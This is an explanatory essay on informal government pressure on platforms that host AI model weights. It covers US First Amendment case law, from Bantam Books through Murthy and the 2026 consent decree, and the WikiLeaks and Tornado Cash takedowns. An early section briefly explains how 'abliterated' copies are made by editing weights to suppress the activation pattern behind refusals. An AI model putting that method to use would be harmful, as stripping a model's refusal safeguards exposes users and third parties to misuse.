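# Informal government pressure on platforms that host AI model weights, and its limits

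## How model weights are hosted and how a government can press a host

Informal government pressure, or jawboning, is an official's use of requests, warnings or threats, without a binding order, to try to change what a private company does. American officials have tried it on bookshops, billboard owners, broadcasters and social media companies. Model hubs, which are websites where people upload, find and download AI models, are a newer target. The largest belongs to Hugging Face, a company with roots in the United States and France. An agency that wanted a model off the internet could ask Congress for a law against it, or call Hugging Face and ask the company to remove it.

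### Weights, adapters and altered copies

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware and can also change it.

Some developers keep a model's weights to themselves and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source, because the standard definition of open-source AI also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. This hardly matters to a government worried about misuse, since the weights are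 enough to run the model.

Model weight files are large but portable. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 28 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 56 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Volunteers also publish compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits and run on a good home computer.

People who want a model to do something new seldom retrain all of it, and often train an adapter instead, a small add-on file that changes the model's output. An adapter might let an image generator imitate a drawing style or depict a particular real person. The usual method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is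 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many. An adapter is therefore cheap to make and easy to share, but it can't be used without the model it fits.

Other users change the weights directly and publish the whole altered copy. Many of these copies are harmless, such as those made to be faster, smaller or better at Portuguese. Some no longer refuse harmful requests, and their makers tend to label them "uncensored" or "abliterated". One way to make them is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce it.

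These copies are popular. In late October 2026, four of the top thirty trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page had one of those two labels. One of them, an image generator, showed 2.18 million downloads. The list also included a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, last updated eleven days earlier, and an "uncensored" copy of it, last updated ten days earlier.

So "the model" an official wants removed may be a great many files. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, put the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more added each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

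### Downloads and hosted tools

Hugging Face also lets people use open-weight models without downloading them, through browser tools called Spaces that run the model on a remote computer. In 2024 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, Hugging Face explained what each way of using a model allows. A web application suits people with little or no experience of AI, but they cannot build on it. A programming interface lets the provider monitor use, limit the rate of requests and block a customer. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer has full control, and the developer has little chance of noticing a breach of the terms.

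If Hugging Face removes a Space, everyone who relied on that page loses the tool at once. Removing a file of weights prevents new users from downloading it there, but earlier downloads still work, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. An agency trying to stop casual misuse by people with no technical skill might therefore achieve more by getting one popular Space removed than by getting the underlying model removed.

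### What a hub does, and how few there are

A hub stores files and keeps their earlier versions. It also helps people find them through search, uploaders' descriptions, and rankings such as the trending list. It can gate a file, so that users must ask for access, or mark it as sensitive. Hugging Face told the Commerce Department that when a new risk emerges, a platform can add a warning, steer users towards a safer model, gate the file or remove it. Officials can therefore ask for much less than deletion. The milder steps are also harder for outsiders to notice, because a drop in the search results leaves no obvious sign like the dead link left by a removed page.

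Developers can release model weights without a hub. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok model by posting a torrent link, which lets users' computers pass the file directly to one another. With a torrent, an official has no central host to call. Most people still prefer a hub. Hugging Face pointed out that a torrent offers no way to update the information that comes with a model, and that downloaders have to trust whoever shares it.

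Hugging Face has been the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from the site. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, also takes its main data from Hugging Face. This shows that researchers treat the site as the main place to study open models, but it doesn't establish the company's share of all hosting, because Hugging Face's logs don't cover activity on other sites.

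The site is also growing fast. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. By September 2026 it had over 18 million users and 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies were using it, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post in which NVIDIA's chief executive announced the $12.9 billion purchase. The autumn report also listed a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to 凤凰网's summary. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the repositories (project folders) that appeared in September.

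A small share of models receives nearly all downloads. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, about 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads as of summer 2026, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is roughly 44,000 of the site's 2.96 million model repositories. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site counts requests for certain files, many of which may come from automated systems, so the number of people downloading models is unknown. Even so, a government that could get a few thousand well-chosen pages removed would affect most of the download traffic.

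The other hosts matter for particular kinds of file or users. Civitai specialises in image and video generation, and much of what it hosts is adapters. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mainly hosts program code. It held over 5 million AI-related projects by late 2025, up from a million in 2020, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, does for Chinese users much of what Hugging Face does elsewhere, and informal requests from US officials have little influence on it.

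### From criticism to statute

A government that objects to a model on one of these sites can respond in several ways, which the table lists from least to most forceful.

| Action | What the government does | Informal pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | An official says in public that the host should not carry the model | Yes |
| Security advisory | An agency publishes a warning that the model is dangerous to use | Yes, if the aim is to make hosts drop it |
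| Private request | An official asks the host, by phone or email, to remove the model | Yes |
| Inquiry letter | An official sends written questions about the model and sets a date for answers | Yes |
| Threat to use an unrelated power | An official hints that refusal could cost the host a contract, a licence or a merger approval | Yes |
| Formal order | An agency or court directs the host to act, under existing law, with a penalty for refusal | No |
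| Statute | A legislature forbids the hosting of a class of models | No |

Officials used these informal steps long before AI. The legal scholar Volokh (2025) gave several examples in testimony to a US Senate committee. In 1980 a New York City official wrote to department stores asking them not to stock a board game that mocked welfare claimants, and told them their cooperation would be a public service. A federal commission on pornography sent companies, including 7-Eleven, testimony that they sold such material. It invited them to reply by March 1986 and said it would take silence to mean they had no objection. A borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about a sign he found intolerant. He had no direct control over billboards, but he mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company drew from the borough and told it to contact his lawyer.

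Governments can also act formally. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reached a settlement with a Californian company that included the removal of a facial recognition model. Unlike informal pressure, the settlement was binding and its terms were public. Legislation is rarer still. Mozilla records that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

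The order in the table is only a rough guide to how much pressure a host will feel, because that also depends heavily on who is speaking. Volokh notes that the New York official ran a welfare agency with no enforcement power over shops, and asks how the same letter would have looked coming from a sheriff. A company may worry more about a polite email from the department that licenses its exports than about a senator's angry speech. US law allows officials to persuade but not to coerce, and the test for coercion is whether the recipient could reasonably understand the official to be threatening adverse government action. Volokh observes that it can be hard to tell whether a request has an "or else" behind it.

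### Why an agency might ask, and why a host might agree

The most obvious advantage of an informal request is speed. At the summer's rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, more than 30,000 would appear in the six months a bill might take to pass. An agency can make a request on the day a model appears, and it doesn't need a majority in Congress, which has been slow to agree on anything in this field. The agency can also probably stay out of court, at least at first, because a request made by phone may leave no document for the host to challenge. A formal order would leave one, and a challenge might raise the awkward question of whether publishing weights is protected speech.

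A host is often easier for a government to reach than the person who uploaded a model. The uploader may be anonymous or abroad, in Hangzhou for example, while Hugging Face gave the Commerce Department an address in Brooklyn. Speech on the internet has countless publishers, but so few companies handle most downloads of open weights that an official could speak to all of them in an afternoon.

An agency that makes an informal request gives up the power to compel the host. The host can refuse without consequence unless the official has some other leverage over it. The request also doesn't apply to other hosts, so a model removed from one hub can reappear on another.

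Many hosts would still comply, some for good reasons. A company may agree that a file is dangerous, or learn something from the official that it did not know. Volokh gives the example of a newspaper that holds a story after security officials warn that it would get intelligence sources killed. In its 2024 comments, Hugging Face compared models built for harassment or for nonconsensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people, made or shared without their consent) to malware, and called explicit guidance on categories of misuse essential. A hub that has asked for guidance may well welcome a call from an official. This makes it harder to prove later that the government caused a removal, since the host might have removed the file unprompted.

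A host may also comply out of fear. A company that depends on officials for approvals and contracts has reason to watch for implied threats. In a 1969 labour law case, the US Supreme Court held that workers, because they depend on their employer, will pick up hints that a more disinterested listener would dismiss. Volokh thinks similar logic may apply to firms and their regulators. The federal cybersecurity agency told social media companies in its emails that it neither had nor sought the ability to remove content, but Volokh thinks an official would have to do considerably more than that to dispel a serious concern about coercion.

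Commercial incentives also favor giving way, at least for most files. A hub earns almost nothing from one model among three million, and a dispute with a government could be very expensive. Few people would notice the loss of a page with fewer than 200 downloads. A hub has more reason to resist over a model like Qwen, on which other users have built more than 170,000 others. Companies rely on those files, and dropping them would damage the hub's standing as a neutral place to publish. Huang promised to preserve that neutrality when he said that Hugging Face would go on supporting models "from every model builder". If this is right, hosts will give way most easily over obscure files and resist hardest over widely used ones, which are the models a national security agency is most likely to care about.

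That is a guess based on incentives. Officials have pressed online hosts since well before model hubs existed, and their attempts can show whether a request without a legal order is enough to make a host remove something its own rules allow, and whether removal stops people who want the material from getting it.

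## Where US courts draw the line between persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Since 1963, the Supreme Court has applied it to officials who coerce an intermediary, such as a book distributor, to silence someone else. Plaintiffs have struggled to enforce this rule. They must prove that the government caused the intermediary to remove their speech, and even those with a good case may get no remedy.

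The rule protects speech, and whether model weights count as speech is a separate dispute. Courts developed the rule in cases about paperbacks, classified ads, insurance and social media posts.

### Bantam Books v. Sullivan

The Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) arose from a campaign by the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which the state created in 1956. The commission's nine unpaid members could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but they could recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general. They voted on which books and magazines were objectionable for readers under 18, then wrote to the distributors on official stationery.

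Max Silverstein & Sons, which distributed four New York publishers' paperbacks in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. The commission typically asked for the firm's cooperation or thanked it in advance. It usually reminded the firm that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions, and it mentioned that the police had the list. In the first notice, the commission's secretary added that the attorney general "will act for us in case of non-compliance". By January 1960 the list included more than a hundred publications, among them the bestselling novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. Rhode Island's attorney general later conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

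Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles and sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops. A police officer usually visited soon after each notice to ask what the firm had done.

The publishers sued. Rhode Island answered that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, agreed that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring it. But he found that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily, because people take "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution seriously. The Court ruled against the commission despite its lack of formal power.

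Much of Brennan's reasoning concerns the safeguards that the informal route skipped. A prosecutor has to prove at trial that a book is obscene. The commission listed books without notifying the publisher beforehand, holding a hearing or explaining its objection, and no court reviewed its choices. It claimed to be protecting the young, but adults lost access to the books too. Brennan treated this as a prior restraint, which is state suppression of a publication before any court has found it unlawful. American courts are very hostile to prior restraints. A takedown that follows an official's phone call to a model hub can have the same defects, in that the uploader gets no hearing and careful users lose the file along with careless ones.

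The Court's ruling still lets law enforcement officers talk privately to a distributor if their real purpose is to help the distributor obey a valid law. Justice John Harlan, the only dissenter, would also have let the commission publish its opinions and ask for cooperation, provided it dropped the overbearing language. Later courts have come fairly close to Harlan's position when they have found no threat.

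### Backpage v. Dart

In 2015, Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to stop ads for sex-related services on the classified site Backpage.com. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, asking them to "immediately cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy ads on sites like Backpage. He described himself as a father and a caring citizen as well as the sheriff, and asked each company to name, within a week, a person he could work with.

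A strategy memo by Dart's staff, which Volokh quotes in his Senate testimony, had proposed "reminders" to the companies of their own possible liability, including prosecution for money laundering. The letter ended on that subject. The federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, concluded that Dart had gone beyond giving his opinion and was trying to compel the companies to act. The court quoted his request for someone to "work with" and added its own translation, "harass, pester", in brackets.

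Dart wrote to a supplier the website could not do without, rather than to the website or its advertisers, and the court compared this to killing a person by cutting off the oxygen supply instead of shooting. So an official can't avoid the First Amendment by approaching a hub's payment processor or cloud provider instead of the hub. The case also shows how much an internal document can help a plaintiff, because the memo revealed what Dart's office hoped the companies would infer. Few recipients of an official letter ever see the memo behind it.

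### NRA v. Vullo

*National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) is the Supreme Court's leading modern authority. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, offered its members insurance administered by the broker Lockton and underwritten by Chubb and Lloyd's of London. In 2017 Vullo began investigating one of these products, which covered people even for intentional criminal shootings. Such coverage was illegal in New York, as the NRA has conceded.

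In February 2018 a gunman killed seventeen people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Later that month, according to the NRA, Vullo met Lloyd's executives privately and told them that if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, her department would be less interested in its technical infractions, which had nothing to do with the NRA. Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters to insurers and banks, encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. The three companies later signed settlements with fines of $7 million, $1.3 million and $5 million, and gave up NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, including lawful ones.

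All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid First Amendment claim if its account was true. Courts assume the plaintiff's account is true when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the start, and no trial has tested the NRA's. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion sets the current test. The plaintiff must give a plausible account of something the official did that a reasonable person, knowing the context, could take as a threat of "adverse government action". The aim of the threat must have been to punish the plaintiff for speaking or to suppress what the plaintiff says.

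The Supreme Court also rejected several defenses. The insurance was illegal, but an official may not use a genuine violation as leverage against someone's opinions. It also didn't matter that writing insurance policies is not itself speech. Vullo could not defend her offer as leniency, because "comply and I'll look the other way" can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute. By that logic, an official who offered a hub an easier merger review in return for dropping a model would be as open to a First Amendment claim as one who threatened to block the merger.

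Sotomayor explained why pressuring a middleman appeals to officials. It lets them reach organisations they do not regulate, and the middleman is less likely than the speaker to risk a regulator's anger because it cares less about the message. Voters also can't easily punish an official for a threat made in private.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but added a distinction that later decided the case. Governments routinely coerce people when they enforce the law, she reasoned, so coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. The censorship is obvious when an official forces a bookshop, billboard company or other conduit for speech to drop something, but less obvious when the official pressures insurers, which don't carry anyone's message. Jackson thought retaliation, meaning punishment for past speech, might describe the NRA's complaint better.

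### How courts tell a threat from a request

Appeals courts usually look at four factors: the official's tone and choice of words, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. The Supreme Court approved the factors as "helpful guideposts", and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to remind lower courts that they are only guideposts.

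The tone of an official's letter can be misleading. In 2022 the appeals court in New York read Vullo's letters to the insurers as even-handed and non-threatening, which is more or less accurate if they are taken alone. The Supreme Court faulted the appeals court for reading them in isolation. Insurers who knew about the Lloyd's meeting would have understood a mild letter quite differently.

Courts consider how much authority the official has. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a local group in New York receives a strongly worded letter, and it would worry more if the letter came from the federal prosecutor in Manhattan than from a school board in another state. But an official without direct power can still coerce. A court let a case against the Staten Island borough president proceed because a billboard company could reasonably fear that he would use whatever power he did have. A New York welfare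 official who objected to a board game won his case because the judges found that he had made only a sincere appeal.

Courts treat the recipient's reaction as evidence of how a reasonable person would have understood the message. Silverstein's decision to return the paperbacks counted against Rhode Island. In Vullo's case, minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded a view that her investigation had turned the gun issue into a regulatory, legal and compliance matter. A plaintiff who obtains such a document is in a strong position.

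Pressure can be coercive even if the official doesn't spell out the consequences, but they have to amount to more than embarrassment. The federal pornography commission that wrote to 7-Eleven was preparing a report that would identify distributors. The court in Washington found the letter lawful because the commission had threatened no sanction and officials must be free to criticise. A senator who publicly names a hub as a source of dangerous models faces similarly little legal risk.

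The four factors predict outcomes poorly. Three appeals judges applied them to Vullo's conduct and found no coercion, then nine justices endorsed the same factors and reached the opposite conclusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts acknowledge the line is not always clear. The Bloomberg Law commentary *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* argues that the 2024 decision did not make it clearer.

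### Encouragement without a threat

Some plaintiffs argue that they shouldn't have to prove a threat. They rely on *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about nursing homes. The Court said that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave "such significant encouragement" that the law should treat the decision as the state's own.

This theory had its greatest success in *Missouri v. Biden*. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users complained that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and a laptop belonging to the president's son. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, found that White House officials had probably coerced the platforms. It also ruled against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) without finding coercion,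 because CDC staff had met the platforms regularly, told them which claims were misinformation and influenced changes to their rules.

Volokh, one of the NRA's lawyers in the Vullo case, finds some support for this approach in the law on searches. If someone rummages through a roommate's papers and takes evidence to the police, the Constitution's limits on searches do not apply, but they may if the police asked for the search, even politely. He also suggests that a standing programme of requests may deserve more suspicion than an occasional one. Airport screeners who find drugs while looking for weapons may tell the police, but a federal appeals court objected when drug agents set up a reward scheme for such tips.

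He concedes that these analogies are imperfect. The theory is also weak for now. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit on other grounds, so the Fifth Circuit's decision no longer binds anyone, and several appeals courts have held that officials may ask middlemen to drop speech if they don't threaten them. If the theory did prevail, a government laboratory that met a model hub every month to go through dangerous uploads could become responsible for what the hub removed, even if the laboratory never threatened anyone.

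Volokh thinks Congress may have to draw the line between persuasion and coercion that courts are reluctant to draw. The Senate committee he addressed had proposed disclosing agencies' contacts with private companies about speech and giving platforms a channel to report pressure. It also wanted safeguards to keep federal AI programmes, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from curtailing speech in the name of preventing harm.

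### Murthy v. Missouri and the problem of proof

The Supreme Court heard *Missouri v. Biden* as *Murthy v. Missouri*, named after Surgeon General Vivek Murthy. On June 26, 2024, four weeks after ruling for the NRA, the Court ruled six to three against the plaintiffs, two states and five individual users. It held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

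Standing, the right to bring a case, requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. An injunction controls future conduct, so a plaintiff who wants one must also show a substantial risk of being harmed again soon. Past removals can help show a pattern, but they aren't enough on their own.

The causal part is traceability. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, required a showing that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform had then restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on that topic. A general account of the government pressing platforms and platforms removing posts was not enough. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Barrett found no "concrete link" of this kind.

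The main obstacle for the plaintiffs was that the platforms had their own rules and, as Justice Barrett pointed out, had moderated similar posts before the officials got involved. Facebook, for example, announced broader rules on Covid-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before the White House began contacting it. Platforms also told White House officials several times that a post the officials had flagged broke no rule. The plaintiffs also had trouble showing a risk of future harm, since most of the contacts over the pandemic had died down by the time they sued in 2022. Even if a court ordered the government to stop contacting the platforms, they could go on enforcing their policies.

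Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. He thought at least one of the users, Jill Hines, had proved enough to sue. He also argued that internet platforms are easier to pressure than other news sources because they depend on a federal law that shields them from liability for users' posts, are exposed to antitrust suits, and want the US government's help against foreign regulators.

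The *Murthy* majority ruled on proof and did not decide whether anyone had coerced the platforms. For AI models, proof may be the more important issue. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that "challenging backdoor censorship just got a lot harder". A hub that removes a model under its own rule against malicious models after an official calls is in much the same position as Facebook. The uploader would have to show that the hub would otherwise have left the file up, using emails that only the hub and the agency have.

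A court can order officials and the platform to hand over emails between them, but the plaintiff usually needs some evidence before it will do so. Officials sometimes provide that evidence by boasting. Before *Rosado v. Bondi*, a suit over tools for tracking immigration enforcement, the government announced its part in having one of the tools removed.

### Whether the speaker or the host should sue

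In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court held that the publishers could sue over the commission's threats to their distributor, even though they had never received a notice themselves. The commission had meant to stop the circulation of their books, and the distributor had little reason to fight for them. A wholesaler that loses a few titles out of hundreds won't pay for lawyers, whereas the publisher loses its investment in the book.

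The same split in incentives is sharper for model hubs. The hub knows exactly what the official said but loses almost nothing by removing one file. The person who made the model has more to lose but may never learn that the official called. People who only wanted to download the model are in an even weaker position to bring a challenge. In *Murthy*, the plaintiffs also argued that they had a right to hear what others would have posted, and the majority rejected this as far too broad without a specific connection to a silenced speaker.

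A company that suffers for refusing a government demand can sue on its own behalf, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did in 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans, and that Anthropic publicly refused. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred agencies and government contractors from doing business with it. A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. EFF says the sanctions would otherwise have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars.

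Anthropic claims retaliation. Under the usual test, the plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech and that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech. In Anthropic's case, the government could argue that it had real security concerns. EFF argues that the government wanted to punish an uncooperative company.

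Anthropic could trace its injury to the government much more easily than the users in *Murthy* could, because the government had acted openly against Anthropic itself and the claim didn't depend on why a third party had changed its mind. A hub that lost a federal contract after refusing to remove a model could bring a similar claim, although it would have to show that the refusal led to the loss, and a hub that quietly complied would have no such punishment to challenge.

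A company still depends on the government after winning an injunction. EFF says that under a later executive order, the administration barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic responded by shutting both down. EFF does not claim to know whether this was further punishment or a misguided security measure, but other companies' lawyers would notice the sequence either way.

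### What a successful plaintiff can win

An injunction works best against pressure that is still going on. Backpage could ask a court to stop a sheriff in the middle of his campaign. If a platform removed a plaintiff's file after one conversation with an official last year, the court may have nothing left to stop, and *Murthy* requires evidence that the pressure will happen again.

A plaintiff who seeks damages for past harm faces qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Earlier decisions must have put the illegality of that sort of conduct "beyond debate", not merely stated a general principle.

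The NRA ultimately lost its case against Vullo, even after winning in the Supreme Court. The justices had considered only whether the NRA had a valid claim, and they sent the case back to the Second Circuit in New York. *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2d Cir. July 2025) ended it. The judges accepted that the law had long forbidden officials to coerce speakers or the conduits that carry their speech. But Vullo had pressed insurers to stop writing policies, and before 2024 no binding decision had held that this could violate the NRA's rights. The court added that it had itself decided the question wrongly in 2022, so it could not reasonably expect a state official to have known the answer in 2018.

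The NRA had cited *Backpage*, in which a sheriff also targeted a plaintiff's business partners. The Second Circuit called this "a closer call", but distinguished it because blocking card payments stopped people from buying ads, which affected speech more directly. The NRA petitioned the Supreme Court again, and the justices refused the petition on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. They gave no reasons, and Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reports that none of them noted a dissent. The NRA's suit had helped to clarify the law, but nearly eight years after filing it, the NRA had won no damages from Vullo.

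Officials will find the same defence harder to use for conduct since May 2024, because the Supreme Court's decision gives them notice. It may also be harder to use when the target is a model hub, because a hub stores and distributes other people's files, which makes it much more like Silverstein's warehouse than like Lloyd's of London. But an official could argue that no court had clearly established a right to publish weights.

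Even a conduit or a speaker can lose a lawsuit if the threat was vague, because the officials who made it may be immune. In an earlier case, *Zieper v. Metzinger*, police and FBI agents repeatedly contacted a filmmaker and visited his home to get a film taken off the internet. The Second Circuit found that a jury could call this coercion, but it gave the agents immunity because they had been less explicit than the Rhode Island commission.

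Federal officials are also harder to sue for damages. The statute that lets people seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights covers state and local officials like Vullo, but not federal officials acting under federal law. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to create an equivalent claim for First Amendment retaliation. Someone whose model was taken down because of a call from a federal agency would therefore probably have to seek an injunction, and would face the same standing requirements as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

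### The Missouri v. Biden consent decree

After *Murthy*, the case returned to Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana, who allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence of standing. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order accusing the Biden administration of censoring Americans by pressing social media companies. His administration was now defending a lawsuit whose central accusation it agreed with, and the two sides settled in March 2026.

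The *Consent Decree* from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana opens with broad principles, but its binding terms are much narrower. In the opening, the parties agree that modern technology does not change the government's duties under the First Amendment, and that calling speech "misinformation" does not remove its protection.

| Subject | What the decree covers | What it leaves out |
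|---|---|---|
| Agencies | The surgeon general, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | The White House, the FBI and every other agency |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or X, LinkedIn and YouTube | All other companies, including model hubs and app stores |
| Speech | Posts by three individuals, and official posts by the states of Missouri and Louisiana | Everyone else's posts |
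| Conduct | Threats of legal, regulatory or economic punishment to get protected speech removed or demoted; directing or vetoing a platform's decisions unilaterally | Sharing information, and saying that a post is wrong, if no threat goes with it |
| Duration | Ten years | Anything later |
| Enforcement | A court may order an agency to retract a statement and may declare it void | Fines and damages |

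The plaintiffs must give the agencies a list of their accounts. If the plaintiffs suspect a violation, they have to raise it with the agency and wait at least fifteen business days before going to court. The agencies admit nothing, and they keep any power that the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or a court order gives them. A separate clause preserves the government's authority to investigate crimes and threats to national security. An agency would probably describe its interest in a dangerous AI model in the same terms.

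Supporters call the decree a landmark. Eric Schmitt, who filed the case as Missouri's attorney general and is now a senator, said Missouri had "won big". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that called the decree an example "future litigants can throw back in the government's face". This view has some merit, since three agencies have accepted a written ban on threats and had to tell all their employees about it. The ban on directing or vetoing a platform's decisions also applies without proof of a threat.

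Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* argues, by contrast, that the decree forbids what the First Amendment already forbids and permits most of what the Biden administration did, which was to share information and complain. It also notes that two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take jobs in the Trump administration. Even the *Post* conceded that the decree would not affect Brendan Carr, the head of the federal broadcasting regulator. In 2025 Carr told broadcasters that they could deal with the comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way".

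Techdirt is right about the decree's reach but wrong to treat *Murthy* as a finding that no coercion took place. The majority doubted much of the evidence but did not rule on that question, and the settlement means that no court will rule on it in this case. The same is true of *Berenson v. Biden*, a suit over pressure on Twitter, whose settlement the Justice Department (2026) announced in May. In both cases an administration settled claims about its predecessor's conduct, and neither settlement set a precedent that would bind officials dealing with other companies. The decree would not stop CISA, one of the agencies most likely to warn the public about an unsafe model, from asking Hugging Face to take that model down.

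## WikiLeaks at Amazon and Tornado Cash at GitHub

In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, a day after a senator's staff contacted the company. In August 2022 GitHub took down the source code of Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the tool. As far as is publicly known, no official had ordered either company to remove anything. The senator had no power over Amazon's hosting business, whereas the sanctions were legally binding but aimed at someone other than GitHub, which had to guess how far they applied.

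### Amazon drops WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables on November 28, 2010. According to *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011) by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, it held about 250,000 cables but released only a few hundred in the first month, almost all of which newspapers had already published in redacted form. Within hours of the first release, unknown attackers were flooding the site with traffic. WikiLeaks moved the cables to Amazon's cloud hosting service, which was large enough to withstand the attacks.

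The move also put the cables on the servers of a well-known American company. Joe Lieberman chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and his staff read in the press that Amazon was the host. They contacted the company on Tuesday, November 30, to ask for an explanation, according to the committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*. On Wednesday morning Amazon told them it had dropped the site. Lieberman announced this the same day and called on any other company hosting WikiLeaks "to immediately terminate its relationship with them". He said he would also ask Amazon about its dealings with WikiLeaks and how it would prevent a repeat.

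Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reproduces a statement in which Amazon denied that either a government inquiry or the attacks, which it said it had fended off, had prompted its decision. Amazon said it acted because WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. It argued that WikiLeaks did not control the rights to the cables and could not credibly have redacted 250,000 documents carefully enough to keep innocent people safe. *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reports that WikiLeaks replied on Twitter: "It is one thing to be cowardly. Another to lie about it."

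The timing is the best evidence against Amazon's account. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Wikileaks Have a First Amendment Case Against Joe Lieberman?* (2010) points out that less than 24 hours passed between the committee's phone call and Amazon's decision. Amazon's stated reason also relied on a factual mistake, since WikiLeaks had not published anything like 250,000 cables. The mistake doesn't prove that the reason was a pretext, because Benkler found it in more than 60% of print news reports, and Amazon's managers may have believed it. The press coverage that alerted Lieberman's staff could also have alerted Amazon's managers, which would explain the timing.

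Lieberman made his public call in a statement that reported Amazon's decision as already made, so the dates don't fit Benkler's account of the removal as a response to that call. If Lieberman influenced Amazon, he did it through the private contact the day before, which his committee described in one sentence. Human Rights First (2010) wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to ask which parts of the government had contacted the company and how it had made its decision.

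Tableau, which makes software for displaying data, was much more open about its reasons. WikiLeaks had posted charts on Tableau's free service, and the company removed them on Wednesday afternoon. *Why we removed the WikiLeaks visualizations* (Tableau, 2010) stated that the company had done so in response to Lieberman's public request. It also cited Tableau's rule that users may upload only material they have the right to share. Lieberman's request plainly caused this takedown, but he had not threatened anyone, so a court would probably have treated the request as lawful persuasion. Two months later, Tableau (2011) set up a formal complaint process, with closer scrutiny of removal requests, and an outside advisory board.

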